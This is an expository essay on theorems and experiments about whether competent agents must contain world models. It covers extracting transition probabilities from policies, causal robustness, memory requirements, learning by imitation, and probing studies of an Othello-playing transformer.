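The agent is a deterministic policy that chooses an action given a goal and the history so far. Its failure rate δ is an upper bound on its regret, which means that for every composite goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability. If the best possible robot gets the machine repaired or reported 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must do so at least 72% of the time.

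The theorem is that an observer can calculate, from the policy alone, an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For P = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the error is at most about 0.075. A failure rate of 0.9 gives the same bound at a depth of 901. So even an agent that achieves only a tenth of what is possible must have an accurate implicit dynamics model, if it does so on long enough goals.

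Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a model and a policy. Richens and colleagues describe their result as the missing third case, which recovers the model from a policy and its goals.

### At most seven, or more than seven

In the proof, an observer gives the agent orders and watches its first action. Suppose a robot gets up an icy ramp on 70% of its tries and otherwise slides back to the bottom. An observer who doesn't know this rate gives it this order: flash your lights or sound your horn now, then try the ramp ten times. If you flashed your lights, reach the top *at most* k times; if you sounded your horn, reach the top *more than* k times.

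After the flash or the horn, all the robot can do is make its ten tries, and chance decides how many succeed. Its first action is therefore a bet on the number of successes. The chances are:

| k | Lights: at most k successes | Horn: more than k successes | Better start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | horn |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | horn |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | lights |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | lights |

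With 10 tries, an optimal robot switches from horn to lights at k = 7. The observer subtracts a half and divides by the number of tries, which gives an estimate of 0.65. The estimate is imprecise because an optimal robot would switch at 7 for any ramp with a success rate between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 tries, the robot switches at k = 70, the estimate is 0.695, and the range of possible success rates shrinks to between about 0.694 and 0.704.

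The robot doesn't have to be optimal. If it sounds its horn at k = 7, its chance of success is 0.38 instead of 0.62, a regret of 38%. Any robot with a failure rate below 38% must therefore switch at the same point as an optimal one. A wrong choice is much worse in longer runs. With 100 tries and k = 50, a robot that flashes its lights will succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts at the order, while one that sounds its horn will almost always succeed. Even a robot with a failure rate of 0.9 can't flash its lights there, so greater depth can make up for poor performance.

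Ten tries correspond to a goal depth of 21, because each try involves two sub-goals (drive up from the foot of the ramp, then reach the top or fail to) and the opening signal adds one more. For 100 tries, the observer can find the switching point with about seven well-chosen orders. The observer repeats the procedure for each combination of state, action and next state. The theorem assumes competence at every composite goal up to depth n, but Richens and colleagues point out that the proof uses only orders of this one kind.

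### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound is uninformative at a depth of 1, and a second theorem shows that a better proof couldn't fix this. Richens and colleagues consider a myopic agent, which cares only about the state immediately after its next action. It is optimal if, for any set of states it might have to reach, it picks the action most likely to reach one of them. They prove that an observer can't narrow down any transition probability from such an agent's policy.

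Suppose someone tells the myopic robot to be at the top of the ramp after its next action, and it drives forwards instead of backwards. An observer can conclude that driving forwards is at least as likely to get it there. But the two probabilities could be 0.02 and 0.01, or 0.99 and 0.98, since the choice only shows how the two actions compare with each other. Repeated tries provide a fixed scale, because the number of successes in ten tries depends on the probability itself.

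This is compatible with the result of Harwood and colleagues, which also applies to agents that maximise reward over a single step, as long as they might start in any state. Such an agent's policy still carries n log₂ m bits, because it rules out whole environments, such as the ones in which driving backwards works better. But a policy can rule out a great many environments while each separate probability could still be almost anything. A dynamics model requires every probability to be roughly right, so the myopic agent has information about the dynamics without having a model of them.

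### A trial with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried the extraction on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. The observer used simpler orders than those in the proof, having the agent choose between a run of successes and a run of failures.

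Every agent tested failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them, but the extraction still worked. At a depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for agents with 10,000. The error also fell as agents became able to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem's bound suggests. Testing the same agent on deeper goals soon stopped reducing the error. For the most experienced agents, it was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.032 at depth 100 and 0.031 at depth 600. The remaining error presumably reflected what the agents had not learned, so more queries would not remove it.

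Richens and colleagues designed these agents to be model-based, so each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with the estimates. The observer had no access to these estimates, so the trial is a fair test of whether the procedure can recover a model from behaviour alone. It is not evidence that training produces a model in agents that were not designed to have one.

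### Chance, hidden states and simpler orders

Nayebi proves a version for agents like these, which do well on average but may fail badly at particular goals. The proof also covers agents whose choices involve chance. The observer adds up the agent's probabilities of betting on "more than k" for every k from 0 to the number of tries, then, as before, subtracts a half and divides by the number of tries. For the optimal robot on the ramp, the sum is 7 and the estimate is again 0.65.

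The sum is also 7 for a robot that randomly decides whether to sound its horn, with a probability equal to the chance of more than k successes. It sounds the horn 65% of the time at k = 6, for example, and 38% at k = 7. Over all values of k, these probabilities add up to the expected number of successes, which is 7. This robot has an average regret of about 6%, but the observer gets the same estimate from it as from an optimal robot.

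Assuming only a low average regret gives a weaker guarantee, however. With 100 tries and an average regret of 1%, Nayebi's bound on the average error is about 0.15, leaving aside a small correction. More tries lower the bound, but never below the average regret, because an agent can have a low average and still be very wrong about a few transitions. Under the worst-case assumption of Richens and colleagues, greater depth eventually removes all the error.

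Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, keeps the worst-case assumption but allows the agent to act randomly, provided that its failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that always chooses its first action by coin toss and then carries out the rest perfectly gets at least half the best achievable success on every either-or order, yet reveals nothing. Below one half, the observer can still extract a model, but a less accurate one. For P = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, allowing randomness raises the error bound from 0.075 to about 0.12.

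The orders can also be much simpler. The full order about ten tries lists all 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures, and the one for 100 tries lists about 10³⁰. Cifuentes needs only two sequences per order, much like those in the 20-state trial. On the ramp, two failures in a row have a probability of 0.09, three have 0.027 and ten successes in a row have 0.028. An optimal robot therefore bets on two failures rather than ten successes, but on ten successes rather than three failures. Those two choices alone show that the ramp's success rate is between about 0.70 and 0.755. The error of this method shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, while the general bound of Richens and colleagues shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

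Cifuentes also extends the result to partial observability. The theorem still holds if every state looks the same to the agent, a consequence he calls counterintuitive. A robot that can't see anything can sound its horn and then drive about at random. Since there is no deadline, it will eventually have driven up from the foot of the ramp ten times, and it will succeed or fail at the order without ever finding out which. Only the first action takes any judgement, and Cifuentes remarks that for this the robot only needs to calculate which result is more likely.

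This extension requires goals to be stated in terms of true states. If the orders mention only what the robot can observe, and every state looks the same, an optimal robot needs no transition probabilities. Cifuentes leaves open what an observer could recover in less extreme cases. He also warns that the result might fail if the agent had to be quick, because random driving would no longer be optimal. The memory theorems in the last section deal with hidden states differently, by testing predictions of observations.

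### Whether ordinary goals are like this

The blind robot shows that the proof has little to do with competence as people usually understand it. A robot could begin every order correctly and still take three weeks to reach the bakery. Harwood and colleagues object that the class of goals feels unnatural, and that succeeding at it is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. If so, the theorem assumes most of its conclusion. Richens and colleagues expect many other sets of tasks to support the same conclusion, but they don't prove it.

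There is some reason to think they are right, because ordinary tasks can amount to threshold bets, as the tiger game did. Suppose each try at the ramp takes a minute, so the robot needs 1/0.7, or about 1.43, minutes on average to get up it. Customers live in different places, so the detour around the ramp varies in length. A robot that minimises its expected driving time will take the detour when it lasts 1.4 minutes and the ramp when the detour lasts 1.6. Someone who sees both choices and knows the detour lengths can conclude that the ramp works between 62.5% and 71.4% of the time. Different detour lengths set different thresholds for the ramp's success rate, as different values of k did in the proof.

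As in those bets, though, small errors do little harm. A robot that takes the ramp when the detour lasts 1.4 minutes loses less than two seconds on average. If few customers live where the ramp and the detour take about the same time, the robot needs only a rough idea of the ramp, and if nobody lives beyond the ramp, it doesn't need to know anything about it. Competence at many goals requires a model of what those goals depend on, but the model only has to be accurate enough to avoid mistakes that matter. This requirement extends to every transition in the environment only if the goals test the agent as thoroughly as those in the proof.

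### Whose model it is

The theorem guarantees only an implicit model. For the orders in the proof, the agent could use a lookup table that stores no probabilities but still implicitly contains a model of the environment's dynamics. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and with 50 tries each combination needs about 50 answers. Each answer is either "lights" or "horn", so the full table of about 100,000 answers would take up about 12 kilobytes.

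A table can't cover all composite goals, though. Even at depth 1, a goal can involve any subset of the 100 pairs of state and action, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ subsets. An agent that could achieve any composite goal would have to work out its answers from something smaller than a table, and the transition probabilities are the obvious candidate. This original intuition about what all the goals share is a better argument for an explicit model than the theorem is. It assumes that memory is limited, which the theorem does not, and it requires a breadth of competence that the agents in the 20-state trial didn't have.

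One might also suspect that part of the extracted model comes from the extraction procedure rather than the agent. A balance scale contains no number for the weight of a parcel, but a shopkeeper with a set of known weights can use it to find the weight to the nearest gram. Similarly, the agent only flashes its lights or sounds its horn, while the observer designs the orders, looks for the switching point and does the division that yields 0.65.

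Richens and colleagues reply, in effect, that the information must come from the agent, because the procedure's only input is the agent's policy and the same steps work for every agent and environment the theorem covers. They contrast this with the usual way of looking for models inside networks, which is to train a second system, called a probe, to read states of the world from the network's internal activity. A probe learns from examples, so the model may be partly in the probe. Their argument seems to settle where the information comes from, though the observer still supplies its form, a table of probabilities.

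The procedure can also miss what an agent knows. If an agent has an accurate model but plans badly with it, its choices will be poor evidence about the environment, and a probe might recover more of the model than the procedure does. Richens and colleagues note that the procedure would recover the agent's own beliefs, true or false, if its choices were nearly optimal given those beliefs. But that version assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't be used to show that competent agents need one.

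Richens, Abel and colleagues conclude in *General agents need world models*, the poster that accompanied the paper, that there is "no model-free path" to general intelligence and that researchers should focus on learning good world models. "Model-free" usually refers to training methods that adjust a policy directly, with no separate model for it to use. The theorem implies that any sufficiently general agent produced by such a method will contain an implicit model. It doesn't imply that the method will fail, or that building an explicit model would work better. Brooks could accept the theorem and still connect sensors to motors, as long as he didn't claim that the resulting policy contained no information about the world.

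### Rare events

The error bound is least useful for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the bound is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. With 50 tries, an optimal agent bets on no successes for any transition with a probability below about 1.4%, so it bets the same way on a one-in-a-hundred event as on an impossible one. Richens and colleagues accept that, for any finite depth or positive failure rate, the agent may not need to have learned some rare transitions. They find this intuitive because an imperfect agent can manage with a sparser model.

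Part of this weakness comes from the orders the proof uses. If the environment also contains something like a fair coin, the observer can ask the agent to bet either on the rare event happening at the first try or on a run of heads. Nine heads in a row have a probability of about 0.002 and eleven about 0.0005. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 would have to prefer nine heads to the rare event and the rare event to eleven heads, which fixes the probability of the rare event to within a factor of two either way. An agent that is good at *all* composite goals up to depth 101 therefore has to know a lot about rare events, at least where such comparisons are available, but an agent that is good only at the orders in the proof doesn't have to.

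In everyday tasks, rare events matter mostly when they are disastrous. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a ramp will tip a robot into a canal should affect the robot's route. But the theorem covers only environments in which every state can be reached from every other, where a robot that fell into the canal could always get out and carry on.

### Practising first

In the proof, the robot must flash its lights or sound its horn before it has tried the ramp. If the order let it practise first, a robot that had never seen the ramp could make a hundred practice runs, count about 70 successes, and then bet correctly for nearly every k. Before the practice, its policy would have contained only a way of learning about ramps, and no information about this one.

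Many real tasks allow some exploration, and for those tasks competence requires only the ability to learn. By the time the robot gives its signal, it has information about the ramp in its count of successes. But it gathered that information because this order called for it, and it needs none about the rest of the town. An agent could handle any goal it is given in this way and never contain, at any one moment, more than a small part of the model that the theorem describes.

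Richens and colleagues recognise the distinction. They suggest that an animal may have to succeed without repeated attempts because it could die, in which case their conclusion would apply to it. This is biologically plausible, but an animal can't return from death, so an environment that contains death falls outside their assumptions. They also grant that where nobody can learn a good model in advance, an agent will need to learn some things while acting, at whatever speed the world allows.

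How much an agent must know beforehand therefore depends on how hard it is to find out later. A robot has little reason to store the figure if it can test the ramp in a minute, but good reason to if it gets only one try. The theorem covers the case with one try, and it also assumes that the figure never changes. If the ice melts overnight, a robot with 0.7 built in will give the wrong signal in the morning for several values of k, while a robot that practises first will get most of them right.

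## Why coping with changed environments seems to require causal knowledge

The theorem about many goals assumes that the transition probabilities never change, but in real environments they can, as when ice melts or a council closes a road. An agent that relies on a correlation does well only while whatever produces the correlation stays the same. To keep doing well through many different changes to its environment, an agent seems to need information about what causes what.

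Suppose a robot has to decide each morning whether to cover the parcels in an open yard. It succeeds if it covers them on a rainy day or leaves them uncovered on a dry one. The air pressure is low on one day in four. It rains on 80% of low-pressure days and 20% of the others, and a barometer on the wall always shows the pressure correctly. Then someone sets the barometer to "low" by hand, and it stays there. Three rules that used to do equally well now have different success rates:

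| Cover the parcels when... | Barometer working | Barometer stuck at "low" |
|---|---|---|
| the barometer reads low | 80% | 35% |
| the robot's own sensor finds low pressure | 80% | 80% |
| the barometer reads low, unless someone has set it | 80% | 65% |

The first rule now covers the parcels every day, although it rains on only 35% of days (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2). In the notation of causal models, P(rain | barometer low) is 0.8, but P(rain | do(barometer low)) is 0.35. The "do" marks an intervention, a change that someone imposes on a variable from outside. A log of barometer readings and rain on ordinary days isn't enough to determine the second probability, because the log is equally consistent with the hypothesis that a low reading causes rain, in which case both probabilities would be 0.8.

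To follow the third rule, a robot needs only one causal fact, that the barometer doesn't affect the weather. The second rule also depends on a mechanism that could change, and would fail if someone put a roof over the yard. A robot that could cope with a change anywhere would need to know about every causal link.

### A theorem about known changes

Richens and Everitt (2024) made this intuition exact in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They describe the environment by a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. For the yard, arrows run from pressure to the barometer and to rain. The agent sees some of the variables and makes a single decision, which affects its score (its utility) but not the variables. The yard fits this description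 because covering parcels doesn't change the weather. Richens and Everitt also assume that no single decision is best in every possible environment.

The agent may face any change that alters a variable by a rule depending only on that variable's own value, such as fixing it, shifting it or swapping yes for no. A change can also be a random choice between several such changes, and it can hide some of the agent's observations. The agent is told exactly which change has happened and must then act without practice. Its regret here is the best achievable expected utility minus the expected utility it achieves, whereas the earlier theorems used a ratio.

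According to the theorem, if an agent is optimal after every such change, an observer can use its policies to work out the whole causal network upstream of the utility, including variables the agent never sees. The theorem holds for "almost all" decision tasks, and the exceptions require a precise coincidence. For example, a variable might change how widely an outcome varies but not its average, so an agent that cares only about the average would never need to respond to it.

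If the agent is only nearly optimal, the observer gets approximate probabilities, whose errors grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. The observer may miss weak causal links but won't infer false ones. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to work out a low-regret policy for any of these changes, so in this setting the policies and the model contain the same information.

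### Finding causes from a switch of decision

The observer finds the probabilities by looking for the point at which the agent switches decisions, as in the proof about goals. Suppose the robot has no instruments to look at, and the observer tells it that someone has set the barometer to "low". The robot leaves the parcels uncovered, because the chance of rain is 0.35. The observer then adds that, with probability w, someone will also make it rain, for example with a sprinkler. The chance of rain is now 0.35(1 − w) + w, and an optimal robot starts covering the parcels when this passes one half, at w ≈ 0.23.

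The observer knows how the robot scores but not how the weather works. We write r for the unknown chance of rain with the barometer at "low". The switch shows that r(1 − w) + w = ½, so r is 0.35. Repeating the procedure with the barometer at "high" gives 0.35 again, so the barometer doesn't affect rain. Setting the pressure itself gives a chance of rain of 0.8 at low pressure and 0.2 at high pressure, so pressure does affect rain.

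The observer can now also work out how often the pressure is low. The chance of rain is 0.8 when the pressure is low and 0.2 when it isn't, so for the overall chance to be 0.35 with nothing changed, the pressure must be low a quarter of the time. The full proof works backwards in the same way, from the variables that directly affect utility to their causes, and then to the causes of those. The post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives this chain as the informal reason to expect such a theorem.

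If the robot's regret can be as high as 0.05, it may switch when the chance of rain is anywhere from 0.475 to 0.525. The observer's estimate of r could then be anywhere from about 0.32 to 0.38. That is accurate enough to show that pressure matters, but the observer would miss a barometer that changed the chance of rain by one percentage point. Richens and Everitt also tested a simplified version of the observer's method on 1,000 random simulated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables. The method recovered the causal structure much better than guessing would, even when the agents' regret was fairly high.

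### How much the theorem assumes

The agent has to do well after an enormous number of changes. A yes-or-no variable allows four simple ones: leave it alone, swap its values, fix it at yes, or fix it at no. Three variables therefore allow 64 combinations and twenty allow about a trillion, not counting random mixtures of them. No evolving animal or trained network faces all of these. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes has learned some causal facts but not the full network. For example, if people only ever tamper with the barometer, the agent needs to learn only one exception to its barometer rule.

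The theorem assumes that the agent is told about the change. Richens and Everitt point out that this makes the agent's task easier. The theorem also covers an agent that does well without being told, because that agent could do equally well if it were told and ignored the message.

The lack of practice matters more. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment, and who can't learn its effects by making random decisions. If the robot could watch the weather for a month after each change, it would need only an ability to learn, like the robot that practises on the ramp before it bets. The theorem would still apply to the resulting policies, but the causal information could have come from that month's observations.

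This theorem, too, arguably assumes most of its conclusion, because telling a robot that someone has set the barometer and seeing what it does is close to asking it a causal question. Richens and colleagues raise a similar worry about the kind of causal test that Li and colleagues ask for, since assuming that an agent adapts well to interventions amounts to assuming that it has a causal model. But an experimenter who runs that test can find that the network's behaviour doesn't change as it should. The worry applies more directly to the theorem, which takes successful adaptation as a premise. The theorem goes beyond that premise by showing that even a robot whose only answers are "cover" and "leave" must have information about every causal link upstream of its score.

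The worry applies more directly to the theorem about changed environments, which assumes that the agent adapts successfully. The theorem adds that a robot that can only answer "cover" or "leave" must have information about every causal link upstream of its score.

An agent may need causal knowledge that its training can't supply. If the barometer worked on every day in the training log, a robot trained on that log can't learn from it whether the barometer affects the rain. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem within the problem of adapting. It can't be solved without interventions or further assumptions.

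Their proof also doesn't cover agents whose actions change their surroundings, such as a robot that drives around. They expected that this restriction could be dropped, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) later proved a version without it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

### Agents that have to notice the change

In all these results, the agent's policy takes the identity of the changed environment as an input, and the observer extracts the model by varying that input. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) ask what an agent must store if it has to find out for itself which environment it is in.

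Suppose a flood closes the tunnel on some days and high winds close the bridge on others. The robot reaches the same fork and sees the same view on both kinds of day. Taking the open route is worth 0.5 more than taking the closed one. If the robot's expected score is within 0.05 of the best possible on both kinds of day, it can take the closed route at most 10% of the time on either. If later rewards are not discounted, the theorem of Yamin and colleagues implies that someone could tell the two kinds of day apart at least 90% of the time by examining the robot's memory at the fork.

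The robot can meet this requirement with a one-word label, "flood" or "wind", which is a state representation but involves no causal knowledge. A second theorem by Yamin and colleagues shows that an observer can recover approximate transition probabilities from the agent's memory, but it assumes that the memory is already good enough to predict how well each action would serve a rich set of additional goals.

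An agent could also handle unknown changes with an explicit model. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) extends the belief state to cover both the current state and the change that may have occurred, and shows that standard planning methods can still work. Like the classical results on belief states, this result shows only that the design is possible.

### New goals and new environments

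An agent that handles new goals in one environment needs less causal knowledge than an agent that handles new environments. Richens and colleagues show this with two variables that change within the same time step. Suppose the robot's state includes the pressure and the barometer reading, and both update overnight. The transition function assigns probability 0.25 to both being low and 0.75 to both being high. These probabilities are the same whether the pressure causes the barometer reading or the reading causes the pressure.

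A robot with this transition function can plan for any goal in the unchanged environment, such as telephoning the office on the next low-pressure day. But if someone fixes the barometer at "low", the two causal hypotheses give different predictions for the pressure, and the transition function fits both equally well. A causal model, by contrast, is enough for new goals as well, because Richens and Everitt show that it determines the best policy for any utility defined on its variables.

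The difference shrinks if the robot can set the barometer itself. Setting it to low is then one of the robot's actions, so the transition function has to include what happens to the pressure afterwards. A robot that was good enough at goals involving that action would need to have the information that setting the barometer doesn't change the pressure.

### What would have happened otherwise

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal models, distinguishes three levels of causal question. The first is about which things occur together, the second about what happens if someone intervenes, and the third about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Nayebi proves one corollary about the second level and one about the third.

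The first corollary is that the transition probabilities an observer recovers from an agent's bets are also estimates of the effects of the agent's actions. This requires assuming that each transition probability is close to what it would be if someone outside the system had set the action. Any discrepancy adds to the error. The proof takes a few lines, and most of the causal content comes from the assumption, which is reasonable for an agent that sees the entire state. Richens and Everitt derive the same level of causal knowledge, but they require the agent to have low regret after every change, not just on average.

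The second corollary is that even perfect knowledge of those probabilities is generally not enough to tell what would have happened under another action. Nayebi's proof compares two environments, each with two actions and a hidden fair coin. In the first, the coin alone determines the result. In the second, the coin determines which action produces which result.

Suppose two lanes lead to the bakery. In one town, both lanes are clear or both are blocked, with equal probability. In another, exactly one lane is clear, and each is equally likely to be the clear one. In both towns, the robot gets through half the time whichever lane it takes, so the transition functions are identical. Now suppose the robot takes the left lane and gets through. Had it taken the right lane, it would also have got through in the first town, but not in the second.

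The robot can take only one lane at a time, and the lanes change before its next trip, so knowing which town it is in would never improve its deliveries. If a blockage lasted all day, the knowledge would be useful, because a robot that found the left lane blocked should try the right one only in the second town. But the blockage would then be part of the environment's hidden state, and the question would be an ordinary one about what happens next. (Where nothing is left to chance, the transition function answers both kinds of question.)

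### Predictions learned by watching

An agent that learns by watching others can predict accurately and still be wrong about what its own actions would do. Suppose a human driver can deliver parcels by a ramp, which is icy on half of all days, or by a detour. Parcels sent by the ramp arrive on time 95% of the time when it is dry and 45% when it is icy, while those sent by the detour arrive on time 80% of the time in any weather. The driver can see the ice and takes the ramp only on dry days, so the driver's log, which doesn't mention ice, shows a 95% success rate for the ramp. A robot that can't see ice and takes the ramp every day will succeed only 70% of the time, and would do better always to take the detour.

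*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) gives three standard conditions under which such a log does show the effects of actions. Every action must have some chance of being taken in each situation, the log must include everything that influences both the choice of action and the result, and an action must have the same effect when someone imposes it as it had in the log. The driver's log fails the second condition because it leaves out the ice.

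Yu applies the distinction to systems that predict a future, such as the next few seconds of video, and then infer an action to go with it. If both are trained ideally on the same demonstrations, such a system chooses each action exactly as often as one that copies the demonstrator directly. In the ramp example, both would take the ramp half the time, as the driver does, but because they can't see the ice, they would take it as often on icy days as on other days. They would succeed 75% of the time, which is worse than always taking the detour.

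More data of the same kind wouldn't help. In another town, the ramp might work 95% of the time in any weather, and the driver might avoid it on half of all days for some unrelated reason. The log would look the same, but there the robot should always take the ramp. Yu constructs a family of environments with this problem. Any learner that only watches must do worse than it could in at least one environment, while a single informative intervention allows optimal choices. The robot would need more than one trial, since the ramp usually works in both towns, but a few dozen drives on randomly chosen days would probably be enough to tell the towns apart.

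## Why good prediction seems to require a model

A robot that learns only from a driver's log can't always find out what its own actions would do, but it can learn to predict how the log continues. Many people expect that prediction alone will give a system a model of the world behind its data. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, cite a remark by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. (A token is one unit of a network's input, such as a word or a move in a game.) They call this kind of intuition natural but not formal.

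The argument that good prediction requires a model has two steps. If two pasts lead to different futures, a good predictor has to tell them apart. There are far too many possible pasts to store a separate prediction for each, so a predictor with limited memory has to represent whatever generates the data.

### Hats and gloves

Suppose a worker repeatedly tosses a coin to decide what to put on a conveyor belt that runs past a camera. On heads she puts down a hat, and on tails a pair of gloves, one behind the other. If we write 0 for a hat and 1 for a glove, the camera might record 0110111100. Every run of 1s between two 0s has an even length, so the sequence is called the even process.

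In a sequence of hats and paired gloves, the item after a glove depends on whether that glove was the first of its pair. If it was, another glove is certain to follow. If not, a hat and a glove are equally likely. A predictor that stores only the last ten items can't always determine which case applies, because ten gloves in a row could be five complete pairs, or four complete pairs with half a pair at each end. Its best estimate of the chance of a hat is then one third, when the true chance is either a half or zero. A longer window has the same problem, since a run of gloves can be longer than any window. But once a hat has appeared, a single stored bit that flips with every glove is enough.

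The general version comes from computational mechanics, a theory of what the best possible prediction of a process requires. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give every possible future the same probability. The name is a little misleading, because the definition doesn't involve interventions. After the first hat, the belt has two causal states, "a glove is due" and "nothing is due". A glove is due a third of the time, so the causal state has an entropy of 0.92 bits. *Computational Mechanics* calls this quantity the statistical complexity of a process and interprets it as the average amount of memory the process stores about its past.

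By definition, a causal state is enough for prediction. It is also the smallest summary that is enough. The reasoning is the same as for the "gooder regulator" theorem, with futures in place of decisions. A summary that merged two causal states would give a wrong prediction for at least one of them, so every adequate summary determines the causal state. As before, a predictor that isn't penalized for using storage can keep a complete record.

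The causal state and the next item together determine the next causal state. To keep predicting the items on the belt, a predictor therefore needs a state representation and a rule for updating it. These don't make up a dynamics model, because the rule doesn't cover the effects of actions.

The proof concerns perfect prediction, and near-perfect prediction can require much less. The window of ten items is full of gloves only one time in 32, and a window of twenty only one time in 1,024. If a selection process can't detect errors that rare, selecting for accuracy won't favor the single bit over the window. Selecting for low memory use will, because the window has to store up to twenty times as much.

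### A hundred million disks

The second step of the argument depends on how quickly the number of possible pasts grows. Take an environment with 100 hidden states, 5 actions and 10 possible observations. Over 20 steps there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of observations, without counting the actions. At one byte per sequence, a lookup table would fill a hundred million one-terabyte disks, and a predictor would have to learn each entry separately. The environment's transition function has only 100 × 5 × 99 = 49,500 free probabilities, and 900 more specify how likely each observation is in each state. With these probabilities and a starting belief state, a predictor can update the belief state after each step and make predictions from any of the 10²⁰ sequences.

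The counting argument rules out a lookup table, but it doesn't show that the compact alternative resembles the world. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) shows that many different models can generate exactly the same observations. One valid model uses the whole history as its state. Some models that need less memory replace probabilities with quasi-probabilities, which can be negative. These models are harder to interpret, so pressure to save memory could lead to a model that no one would recognise as a model of the world.

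A regular world may also allow shortcuts to good prediction. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A predictor that names a column at random uses no information about the board, but its move is legal unless that column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, it names a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

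So counting can't settle what a good predictor contains, and researchers have looked inside some.

### A network that learned Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move flips every line of the opponent's discs trapped between the new disc and another of the player's discs. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

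*Emergent World Representations* (2022), an earlier paper by Li, Viégas, Wattenberg and three others, tested whether a network would form its own model of the board. The network was a transformer, the type used in current language models, with 8 layers and about 25 million parameters. It was trained to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, and it received only the moves, with no rules or picture of a board. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which re-examined the released network, it predicts a legal move in 99.94% of positions. It can't have done so by memorising games, because even with only three choices per move there would be about 3.5 billion ways to play the first 20 moves.

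The researchers then trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the network's activations, the numbers passing between its layers. Non-linear probes were 88% to 98% accurate, while linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums, were 76% to 79% accurate.

As with any probe, some of the structure may come from the probe itself. The list of moves determines the board, so a powerful probe could work out the board from activations that merely pass the list along. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility for the non-linear probes. A probe can also score well on easy squares, since a square that nobody has played on is empty. *How High Is 0.6?* therefore compares a probe with a floor, the accuracy achievable by knowing who played on each square and when, without computing any flips. Only accuracy above the floor suggests that the network has tracked the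 flips.

Later work partly addressed the first worry by changing how the probes labelled the discs. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes can read the board after all, if they label each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. This labelling makes sense for a predictor because the rules are the same for both colours. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, which is too simple to work out which discs have flipped over the course of a game, so the network must have done most of that computation.

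Interventions are stronger evidence. Researchers keep the list of moves the same and change only the network's activations, so that the activations encode a different board, such as one with a disc flipped. *MetaOthello* (2026) does this by scaling up the probe's direction for the square's new state and adding it to the activations at every layer. After such edits, the Othello network predicts moves that are legal on the edited board. The probe helps researchers choose the edit but isn't involved in the network's later computation, so it can't be the source of the new moves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls this kind of result strong evidence that the network uses an internal stand-in for the board.

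The method is somewhat blunt, and *MetaOthello* warns that editing all eight layers at once may be excessive. But Li and colleagues point out that editing a single layer in the original experiment also had the intended effect, though it was weaker. They suggest this is because the network builds up its representation of the board over several layers and uses it along the way.

By the standards of the earlier sections, the Othello network has an explicit state representation and uses it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises a series of studies as showing that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven different language models on the game and found that they learned very similar board features.

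Researchers still disagree about how tidy the representation is. A 2024 analysis by jylin04 and others found that an Othello network computes with a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules for particular patterns. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave random labels to boards, trained networks further on a few of these examples, and looked at how each network labelled the rest. If a network relies on the board, two games that reach the same board should get the same label. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), a transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.70 for this consistency, while one with no prior Othello training scored 0.71.

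When they trained a network to output the board, it often got squares wrong in ways that didn't change the set of legal moves. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal next moves. This grouping is coarser than causal states, because two boards with the same legal moves now can have different ones a few moves later. A transformer can perhaps still predict well with the coarser grouping because it can look back at the whole list of moves each time it predicts, much as the commuter could look at a forecast that was still on the screen. The argument from limited memory is therefore weaker for a predictor that can reread its past.

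### Beliefs in the shape of a fractal

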